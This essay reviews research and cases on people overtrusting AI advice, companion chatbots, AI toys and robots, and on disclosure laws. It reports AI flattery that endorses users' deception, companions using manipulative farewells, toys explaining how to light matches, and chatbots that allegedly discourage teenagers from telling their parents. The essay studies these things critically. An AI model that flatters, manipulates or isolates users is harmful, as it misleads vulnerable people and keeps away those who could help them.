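80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Many of them may have been right, so this figure alone is weak evidence that people underestimated the advice's influence. Stronger evidence is that the judgments they said they would have made without the advice still differed according to which advice they had read. They thought that only 67% of the other participants would have judged the same way unaided. Some may have known that the advice had swayed them but wanted to seem consistent.

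The researchers analysed responses from only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skim a chatbot's answer may be harder to influence. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it could not show whether both kinds of advice influenced people or only one did.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group without advice, in Japan. In that group of 111 people, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each considered one of four decisions after reading GPT-4's advice, which was attributed to either ChatGPT or a human expert. The advice shifted judgments about the switch but had no significant effect on judgments about the bridge, where the American study had found its largest effect. Ikeda suggests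 that decisions based on strong negative feelings are harder to influence, which may be true but doesn't explain why the advice influenced Americans' judgments about the bridge. The group without advice had answered a separate, earlier survey, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

People who find decisions hard and worry about getting them wrong were the most easily swayed by advice, whether it came from experts or ChatGPT. How much people trusted AI made no difference. Advice also changed people's choices between surgeons and, in most conditions, between sums of money, so its influence is not limited to moral questions.

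Chatbots have changed since these experiments. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that, from one version to the next, ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas moved towards sacrificing one person to save others. A chatbot that gives consistent advice can have a larger effect on a population. If half the users hear each answer, the opposite influences partly cancel out, but if everyone hears the same answer, it influences them all in the same direction.

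### Do the reasons matter?

Chatbots argue well, so people may follow their advice because the arguments persuade them. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this by giving 1,269 Americans the bridge dilemma with ChatGPT's recommendation, either alone or with its supporting reasons. The table shows how many then thought it right to push the stranger.

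| Named source | Advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Do not push | 27% | 23% |
| A moral adviser | Push | 75% | 78% |
| A moral adviser | Do not push | 18% | 19% |

Removing the reasons made no significant difference for either source. Krügel and colleagues conclude that moral dilemmas are unpleasant to think about and any advice offers an easy way to avoid doing so. On this view, chatbots are influential mainly because they are always available.

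The ratings partly support them. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave its source less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser. Yet the two sources were about equally influential. If people had followed the advice mainly because they trusted its source morally, the adviser should have been clearly more influential.

But the experiment did not measure relief or vary how hard the decision was. People might have treated the bare recommendation as a hint about the right answer, or as a sign of what the researchers wanted. A stronger test would also include easy questions, such as whether to steal a resident's purse. That question should pose no dilemma, so if a chatbot changed someone's answer, the reason would not be that she wanted to escape a hard decision.

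### A robot adviser after three months

Almost all of these people met the machine only once, but the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had spent three months doing command exercises with an assistant. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. Their choices ran along a five-point scale, from about six million soldiers and no civilians dying to about four million civilians and no soldiers dying.

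Each cadet chose first without advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and 49% of those advised by the robot changed their choice, as did 48% of those advised by the human. Next, the assistant recommended that they minimise civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again. By the end, 19 cadets protected civilians more than they had at the start, and only one protected them less.

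One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another that the robot was useful for intelligence but not for advice. One cadet called the human assistant an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. As a group, the cadets had less moral trust in the robot than in the human, but about as many changed their choice after the robot's advice. Perhaps the advice drew their attention to the total number of deaths, which they could weigh for themselves. Several who changed their choice gave that number as their reason.

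The percentages were nearly identical, but with so few cadets, the true difference between the robot and the human could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The second recommendation always protected civilians, which most cadets already leaned towards, so some may have returned to their own view rather than obeyed the assistant. Both assistants had the same title, "Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant", so the experiment could not show whether calling a robot ethical makes it more influential.

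### Effects that outlast the conversation

Advice matters more when it changes how someone judges later than when it sways a single answer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

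| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neither (26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The changes were still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say they had grown stronger, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation. Opinions about punishment changed much less consistently. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion, but asking them directly would have given better evidence.

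The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time, so some of the change may have happened without it. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, because their average rating started near the middle and drift from above and below could have cancelled out. The researchers report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but choosing the direction at random for every act would have avoided the problem. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so the experiment shows what someone could make a chatbot do and doesn't measure how ordinary chatbots affect their users.

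People can also keep habits they pick up from a machine. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people did a classification task with help from a biased AI system. After the help stopped, they kept making the system's errors and extended them to items that belonged equally to both categories. The task was not a moral one, but the result gives some support to Vallor's fear of moral deskilling. A carer who has followed a robot for years might lose practice at moral judgment and also pick up the robot's errors.

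### A chatbot that takes the user's side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models did so even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

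The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 people.

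Unlike in the trolley experiments, the chatbot here strengthened a view that users already held, so they had little reason to notice its influence. Suppose a woman has shouted at her brother for forgetting their mother's birthday. A friend might ask what else was going on in his life that week. A chatbot that has heard only her side tells her that her anger is understandable and she deserves better, and she puts off calling him.

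Some users are in the right, and reconciliation may be a poor goal for them, for example if the other person has been abusive. The researchers also measured willingness to make amends, not whether people later apologised. But their finding about trust is troubling however those users behaved, because trust rose when the chatbot flattered people and so was a poor guide to the quality of its advice. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, make the general point that a language model can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it is competent.

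### Ability, morality or convenience

Trust in ability has the most direct support, from the drone experiments. Convenience is a plausible explanation for the trolley results, because neither the source nor the reasons mattered much and indecisive people were the most easily influenced. It can also affect whether people check on a machine. *The Development of Overtrust* asked people to imagine being on holiday while a robot fed their cat. They could call to check that it was working, but then they would miss a trip to the jungle. Someone who skips the call may trust the robot, or may just want to go on the trip.

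There is less evidence for moral trust, mainly because few experiments varied how moral a machine seemed. The fire, dormitory and drone experiments varied its past errors, its apparent purpose and its appearance. Krügel's team came closer by changing the named source of advice from ChatGPT to a human moral adviser, but a human differs from a chatbot in many other ways. Jackson and Williams studied a robot's response to a wrongful command, and Cheng and colleagues varied whether a chatbot approved of what a user had done. Both teams found effects on people's moral judgments or intentions, but neither showed that people will hand over a decision because a machine sounds principled.

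An experiment could test whether moral talk makes carers more likely to accept a robot's errors. Each carer would get one of two robots that make the same recommendations about falls and headaches, including the same errors. One robot would state its recommendation plainly, and the other would also talk about the resident's dignity and her right to decide. If carers accepted more of the second robot's errors, the moral talk would be the cause. The researchers would still have to ask carers how skilled their robot seemed, because considerate language may make a robot look more competent as well as kinder.

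### People who reject good advice

People can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people watch a statistical model make forecasts. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. People did nearly the reverse in the fire experiment, where they followed a robot they had just watched lose its way. Participants in the forecasting study had time to think and could choose the human forecaster instead, while those in the hallway faced smoke and had a robot pointing them in a direction.

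Later results are mixed. Krügel and colleagues describe some studies in which people avoid advice from algorithms, some in which they prefer it, and some in which the source makes no difference. A general tendency to overtrust machines would not produce this pattern.

It is harder to tell whether people reject good *moral* advice, because the trolley and war dilemmas have no agreed answers. About half of the cadets kept their original choice after the first recommendation, many because they refused to sacrifice civilians. A utilitarian would say they ignored good advice, but many other people would disagree that the advice was good. Experiments on household dangers or missed symptoms could show whether people reject good advice, since a doctor can establish afterwards whether a headache was serious.

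In a real fire, refusing to follow a reliable robot's directions could be deadly. Georgia Tech notes that people often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds, or walk past a nearby emergency exit to leave by the door they know. Robinette's team originally wanted to find out whether anyone would follow a rescue robot at all.

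## Field reports: harm in homes, care and public use

No ethics committee would let researchers leave a confused resident alone with a robot that might ignore a dangerous headache, so evidence of grave harm has to come from ordinary use. The strength of that evidence varies. Some comes from studies in which researchers or consumer groups observed and measured what happened. Some consists of lawsuit allegations that no court has yet accepted. Some consists of established events, such as a bankruptcy or a regulator's order, though people may dispute their causes.

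### An emotional robot in two retirement villages

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, Anouk van Maris and colleagues studied whether a robot's displays of emotion would deceive older people, and whether people would grow attached to the robot. They took a humanoid robot called Pepper to two retirement villages, where 14 residents aged 61 to 90 completed the study. Each resident met Pepper eight times over four weeks, for five to eight minutes at a time, and heard about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

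In its emotional mode, Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch to seem happy, and drooped its head and slowed down to seem sad. Ten people had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one, in varying order. The other four met only the neutral version. Pepper spoke from a script, and a hidden experimenter prompted each step. If someone described a bad experience on a trip, the robot said it was sorry to hear that and went on with the lesson.

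The researchers measured deception indirectly. If people rated the emotional robot as more intelligent or more of a social being, it might have misled them. They measured attachment with nine statements, such as "I have feelings for Pepper".

The ten people who met both versions saw Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did (*p* = 0.046). But this was the only overall difference between the groups on 13 measures of acceptance and perception, and 13 independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about half the time. The ten people's ratings of the emotional and neutral versions did not differ significantly.

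Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow. Two people were strongly attached when the researchers first measured attachment, after four sessions, and stayed that way. They also trusted Pepper more than the five least attached people did (3.75 against 2.75 on a five-point scale). This fits the worry that people overtrust a machine they are fond of, but the comparison covers only seven people.

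At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 said yes, including the two who were strongly attached. All three found the deception acceptable, because without emotions the robot would have been too much like a machine to enjoy. Most of the others said they did not feel deceived because they knew Pepper was a machine, which is close to Sorell and Draper's view.

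These findings are mildly reassuring about a robot displaying emotion during a short history lesson. They show little about trust in a robot's judgment, because Pepper never gave anyone advice to act on. Thirteen of the participants had a partner and said they were not lonely, so the study also misses the people ethicists worry about most. The study could have tested for a more dangerous false belief than one about Pepper's feelings by asking residents what it would do if one of them fell.

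Van Maris, Zook and Dogramadzi (2021) reported in *A new perspective on robot ethics through investigating human–robot interactions* that there seemed to be no adequate tools for determining the ethical impact of long-term interactions between older adults and social robots. A care home buying a robot today can more easily find studies of whether residents enjoy it, as many do with Paro, than studies of whether they rely on it too much.

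### Toys that talk like careful adults

Toys that run on language models combine a chatbot's fluency with a body that a child can hug. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of such toys. The group bought four but could fully test only three.

Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with an animated face, often told testers to ask a grown-up about difficult subjects. A stuffed rocket called Grok refused most questions about dangerous household objects, but it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, had less consistent safeguards. Two of the three toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, and Miko 3 was described on its packaging as a "best buddy".

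Two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous things, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Sellers market both toys, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, for children as young as three. The toys' safeguards weakened as conversations went on, so a parent who tried one briefly in a shop might not notice the problem.

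The panda told a tester that it was important to light a match safely, to avoid burns, and then explained how to do it. Like the robot that praised a girl for putting scissors in a toaster, the panda used the language of safety but missed the most important fact. Its advice would suit an adult with a gas stove, but its customers are children. The bunny suggested several places where people keep plastic bags and offered to help look. A child would probably see the panda as a responsible adult and the bunny as a playmate.

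Two other toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. One, a robotic pet made by Ropet, also took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode that the company says prevents this. Photographing in that mode comes close to Danaher's hidden state deception, whether the cause was a decision or a software fault.

Kumma, FoloToy's bear, had improved by 2026. FoloToy had suspended sales after the first report, and the bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo had also promised a rigorous review, but its bunny failed for the second year in a row. Companies can evidently make these toys safer, but buyers can't tell from a promise whether they have.

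Common Sense Media tested three AI toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, and in *AI Toys* (2026) rated the overall risk of such toys as "unacceptable". It objected particularly to features that create emotional attachment. Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children.

These findings all come from tests, which show what the toys can say. They don't show how often a toy says such things to a child at home, because a tester who asks about knives will get more answers about them than a child who asks for a story. Murray and colleagues caution that a toy can answer the same question differently each time and that they report only a sample. The tests also don't show that any child acted on an answer. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay told NPR that AI toys engender "false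 trust and friendship" (Michigan Public, 2025), but that is an expert's judgment, and PIRG notes that long-term studies do not exist yet.

Chatbots may also help children learn. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which practising with a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. They add that researchers see more promise in systems built for a particular lesson than in the general-purpose chatbots in today's toys.

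### Character.AI: affection from a fictional character

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played characters. The best-known lawsuit against it concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a complaint alleging that the product had drawn him into an intimate and harmful relationship and that the company was responsible for his death.

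Kevin Roose's *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (New York Times, October 2024) reports that the boy knew the chatbot was not a real person. A notice above the conversation also stated that everything the characters said was made up. He became attached anyway, which resembles what Sætra calls partial deception. When he mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot replied in character that it would not let him hurt himself.

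That reply may have been the most misleading part of the exchange. People would expect a friend who said it to stay with the boy or tell his parents, and a chatbot character could do neither. So the boy could have known he was talking to a chatbot and still have wrongly felt that someone was looking after him, though nobody can now establish whether he felt this.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle this suit and several others, according to court filings. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

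The company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy is not evidence that the chatbots caused any deaths, since companies fail for many reasons.

People who confide in a chatbot because it seems discreet also risk having their secrets sold with the business that runs it. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people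 under 18.

### The states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company called ChatGPT safe when it was not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

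The states' explanation of these harms centers on ChatGPT's apparent concern for its users. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the product then abused that trust. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that the company designed the chatbot to simulate human compassion. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called ChatGPT a "fake friend".

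Arizona alleges more specifically that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The care robot that agreed not to tell a resident's daughter that the resident had fallen did something similar. A promise of secrecy can sound like respect for a person's wishes, but it can also keep away the people who would notice that something was wrong.

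The accounts of these suits are much more about compassion than moral wisdom. The states describe people who thought ChatGPT was on their side, and do not appear to rest their case on users who took it for an expert on right and wrong. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some support for that description, since participants trusted a chatbot more when it endorsed what they had done. But those participants were discussing ordinary quarrels, so the results may not carry over to cases as serious as suicide.

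OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It adds that no system can be perfect, and it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

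The average doesn't rule out a serious problem for a few people. If 98 teenagers in 100 spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other two spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. Someone who uses it for homework may also confide in it at night. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that most teenage use is unremarkable, but the lawsuits are about unusual cases.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. State prosecutors had also opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Opening an investigation doesn't establish what part the chatbot played.

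Private plaintiffs have filed many more suits. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports one from a Canadian mother over her daughter's suicide. But not every complaint is a separate piece of evidence. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

### A machine with no moral manner

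Waymo's driverless cars are a useful contrast because they don't claim to care about anyone. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. All of this is established, but the safety comparison is the company's own.

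A human driver who sees patrol cars holding back traffic understands that the officers want everyone to stay behind them, even if there is room to drive past, and probably guesses that there is danger ahead. Reading the situation this way takes some grasp of what other people are doing and why, which the panda also lacked when it explained how to light a match.

Waymo's record therefore resembles that of the robot in the earlier example, which did better than a carer on routine cases and worse on unusual ones. Passengers could be right to trust the car on an ordinary journey but not at a roadblock. A good safety record could have led them to trust it in both situations, although nothing in the car's manner would have misled them.

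The case also shows that a machine can protect people very well without seeming moral. A parent choosing a childminding robot would learn more from figures like Waymo's, broken down by type of hazard, than from talking to the robot, however considerate it seemed. Because the cars failed in public, in front of police officers, the state could act at once. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice in private, often nobody else finds out until something terrible has happened.

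### Why cases can't give a rate

Waymo can report a crash rate because it knows how many miles its cars have driven. A similar rate for chatbots would divide the number of users harmed by something like the number of distressed people who had confided in the chatbot. Nobody outside the companies knows the second number. Lawsuits give only an unreliable count of the first, because some harmed users never sue and some who do may be wrong about the cause.

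Causation is even harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people in distress talk to a chatbot in a year and 1,000 of them would have died by suicide without it. If the chatbot prevents 200 of those deaths and contributes to 100 others, 900 people die. If it prevents 100 and contributes to 200 others, 1,100 die. In both cases, bereaved families would come forward with painful and accurate transcripts, while the prevented deaths would lead to no lawsuits, so the families' cases can't show whether the chatbot raised or lowered the number of deaths.

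Even in the first version, the company would be accountable for any of the 100 deaths that it could reasonably have prevented. A good average does not excuse a defect the maker knew about, just as Waymo's record does not excuse driving around a police car.

Reports of benefit have the same weakness. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those reports deserve the same seriousness and caution as the complaints against Character.AI. The students had chosen Replika and kept using it, so people it had hurt or bored were less likely to be surveyed. Some of the 30 might also have recovered without it.

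A chatbot's apparent concern may help some people and harm others. A chatbot that sounds patient and kind at three in the morning may get one student through the night and persuade another that she needn't call anyone. If so, it is more useful to ask whom apparent concern harms, and after how many hours of use, than whether it is harmful in general.

Case reports are still good evidence that a particular failure can happen. One transcript of a toy explaining how to light a match refutes a claim that the toy would never do so, and gives the maker notice of the problem. Data on how often such failures happen would have to come from the companies' own records. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and on activities involving minors and older people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

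## Remedies: disclosure, product rules and limits on use

Lawmakers have started to regulate humanlike machines without knowing how often these machines do harm. Most of the new rules set what companies must tell users. Other remedies change how the machines behave or keep them out of certain jobs.

### Telling people that it is a machine

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published "principles of robotics". The fourth, which Sharkey and Sharkey quote, is that designers should not exploit vulnerable users by making robots deceptive, and should instead make it clear that a robot is a machine. The principle is only guidance, but several governments now have laws with a similar aim.

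The EU's AI Act has the broadest of these rules. Its current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. Providers can omit the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

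In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems covered, and interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly. Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that something is a machine, but a very lifelike robot pet needs a notice. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects repeated reminders for children and older people, for AI companions, and in areas such as health advice. A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused.

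The table compares this duty with the rules for companion chatbots in two US states, as Freire and colleagues describe them, and with Chinese measures that took effect on July 15, 2026.

| Where | What the rule covers | When users must get a notice | Repeated notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI systems that interact directly with people, including robots | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Likely to be necessary in riskier settings |
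| California (SB 243) | Companion chatbots | When someone could mistake the chatbot for a person | For minors |
| New York | AI companions | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day | Every three hours of continuing use |
| China | Services that imitate a person to provide continuing emotional interaction | Users must know that they are dealing with AI | Every two hours of continuous use, and when a user shows signs of dependence |

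China's measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, ties the two-hour reminder to users who seem dependent, but the full text applies it to everyone, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The reminder concerns time spent, so it might prompt someone to stop and phone her daughter even if it doesn't change what she believes about the machine.

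### What a notice leaves out

According to the European Commission, the EU notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust, but it only has to tell them that they are dealing with something artificial. This helps a person who might mistake a chatbot for a human adviser or a robot seal for a live animal, but it does little for the care-home resident, who knows she is talking to a robot and is mistaken about its judgment.

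In the earlier childminding example, a parent could learn almost nothing about a robot's competence from hearing it talk well about safety. The parent would learn even less from a legal notice, because every robot must give the same one, whether or not it is competent.

A notice could still reduce reliance if people think less of advice from a machine. Naming the sources had a modest effect of this kind in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, but it made little difference in Krügel and colleagues' work on the bridge dilemma.

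Even when a label makes carers rely less on a robot, as intended, it can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose it leads carers to decide for themselves in 70 more cases out of every 1,000, and they are right in 80% of them. That means seven fewer mistakes if the robot would have been right in 70% of those cases, but seven more if it would have been right in 90%.

A notice about performance would be more useful, such as one saying that the robot missed 30 of 100 staged falls. A parent or care-home manager could compare that figure with how many falls a person would miss. Even such a notice might not be enough in an emergency, since some people in the Georgia Tech experiments followed a robot through smoke after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

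### Whether reminders work

Matthias Scheutz once suggested that the law should require robots to remind users continuously that the robots are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent people from becoming attached to robots. They also fear it could spoil the comfort and relief from anxiety that some people get from a robot pet.

The evidence mostly supports their doubt about attachment. The two residents who were strongly attached to the robot Pepper agreed that its emotional displays were deceptive, and did not mind. The Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI became attached to a chatbot despite a notice above the conversation that everything its characters said was made up. These are only three people, and nobody knows how they would have felt without disclosure.

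Freire and colleagues review two studies that suggest disclosure may not make a machine seem less humanlike. Park and colleagues found that empathetic language made a chatbot seem more humanlike when it was explicitly identified as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. In the other study, students spent a week in workshops learning to program Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards they rated it as more intelligent and felt closer to it, but did not rate it as significantly less humanlike. If a week of programming didn't significantly lower those ratings, a pop-up disclosure probably won't either. Carli similarly argues in *Social robotics and deception* that nobody can show that more information always makes robot users more aware.

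None of this research tested the recurring reminders that the new laws require, so their effect over months of use is unknown. Someone who kept a companion chatbot running for seven hours a day would get three notices a day under New York's rule, or more than 1,000 a year. People may stop noticing them. The European Commission warns of such "banner blindness" and advises providers to fit notices to the setting.

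An effective reminder could itself harm some people. A woman with advanced dementia who calms down each evening with a robot seal may be distressed to hear that it isn't alive, forget this overnight and hear it again the next day. She would repeatedly lose the comfort without gaining a lasting true belief. A care home could reasonably spare her the reminders but tell her family plainly what the robot can and can't do, because they might visit less or rely on it to notice a fall. The EU duty makes no such distinction, though it requires providers to adapt notices to vulnerable users.

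Freire and colleagues summarise the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestions for making disclosure harder to ignore. A chatbot could begin with a short explanation of how humanlike cues affect people, or drop its character from time to time. Developers could also regularly prompt users to adjust its personality, as players do in role-playing games. Moving a slider from "cheerful" to "serious" would remind a resident that someone designed the robot's manner, but she still wouldn't know whether the robot could recognise a dangerous headache.

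### Making the machine less misleading

Designers can also remove some of the cues that mislead people. This mainly addresses people's tendency to become attached to robots and confide in them. The evidence that it reduces deference is weaker. In the online drone experiment, people deferred to a machine that used a text box almost as often as to a humanoid robot.

Results also depend on which cues designers remove. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Araujo in which a chatbot with a human name, informal language and a conversational manner seemed more humanlike than a machine-like version. Cohn and colleagues found that using "I" instead of "the system" made no overall difference, so banning the word "I" might achieve little. Removing cues also has drawbacks, because they often make machines easier to use and, as some of the residents who met Pepper said, more enjoyable.

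Some misleading behaviour has no such excuse. De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions used manipulative farewell messages to keep users from leaving. One app, Flourish, did not, which shows that companies can do without them. China's measures require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures also forbid providers from flattering users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.

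The ban on excessive flattery comes closest to addressing the problem that Cheng and colleagues found, in which people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side in a quarrel. Regulators will have trouble deciding how much agreement is excessive, since some users are in the right. Companies could also lose customers under the ban, because users preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

Having robots flag decisions they are uncertain about addresses misplaced reliance more directly. In the earlier example of routine and unusual decisions, a carer who always followed the robot got 895 of 1,000 right, and could reach 935 only by knowing which cases were unusual. If the robot flagged half of the 100 unusual cases and no routine ones, she could decide those 50 herself and reach 915.

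This works only if the robot's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Freire and colleagues suggest a banner that recommends checking when confidence is low, but they warn that a language model's stated confidence is not calibrated. A robot that classifies scissors in a toaster as a craft project with high confidence would give no warning. The lack of a warning could even make things worse if the girl's father has learned to expect one when the robot is unsure.

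A robot can also refer moral questions to a person. China's measures require something like this in extreme cases. Providers must collect contact details for a guardian or emergency contact, and promptly contact that person if a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm or faces a major financial loss. A care robot under such a rule could not honestly promise the resident complete secrecy. The rule would make her safer after a second fall, but she might stop telling the robot things if she knew it might call her daughter.

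Referral also takes time and staff. A robot that asked a nurse about every request would save her no work, and she might start approving its suggestions without reading them. A robot that asked only about moral questions would have to recognise them, which is part of the judgment it lacks. Simple rules, such as calling a nurse after any fall followed by a headache, could help with predictable cases. They would not help Scheutz's patient, who wakes in pain when the robot cannot reach anybody.

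### The levels framework applied to a care robot

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani also intend their scale of what a machine claims about itself to help designers decide how humanlike a product should be. They ask whether each humanlike claim is necessary for the machine's function, socially appropriate and ethically permissible. The table applies their four levels to the care robot after the resident's second fall, using invented replies.

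| Level | What the robot claims | Where it might be permissible | What the care robot might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | Cleaning, delivery and rescue robots | Sound an alarm at the nurses' desk |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | Most applications | Say "I am only a machine, but my program recommends calling a nurse" |
| 2 | Aims of its own, left uncorrected | Where there is a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits | Say "I think we should call a nurse" |
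| 3 | Emotions, beliefs or a lasting self | Rare life-or-death cases | Say "I'm frightened for you, so please let me call a nurse" |

At every level, Babel and colleagues want explicit consent from the user or a guardian. They would replace the usual small print with a conversation, including examples, about the robot's aims, the methods it may use and the risks. The resident could then decide in advance whether she wants a robot that pretends to be frightened for her.

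When the robot first told her that it understood her and would respect her wishes, it was at or near level 3. A minor fall is not a matter of life and death, so under this framework its designers should have chosen a lower level. After the second fall, level 3 might become permissible. Babel and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that tells a chemotherapy patient it will be upset if she doesn't take her medication. But the care robot could switch levels at the right moment only if it recognised the emergency, which it may not be able to do.

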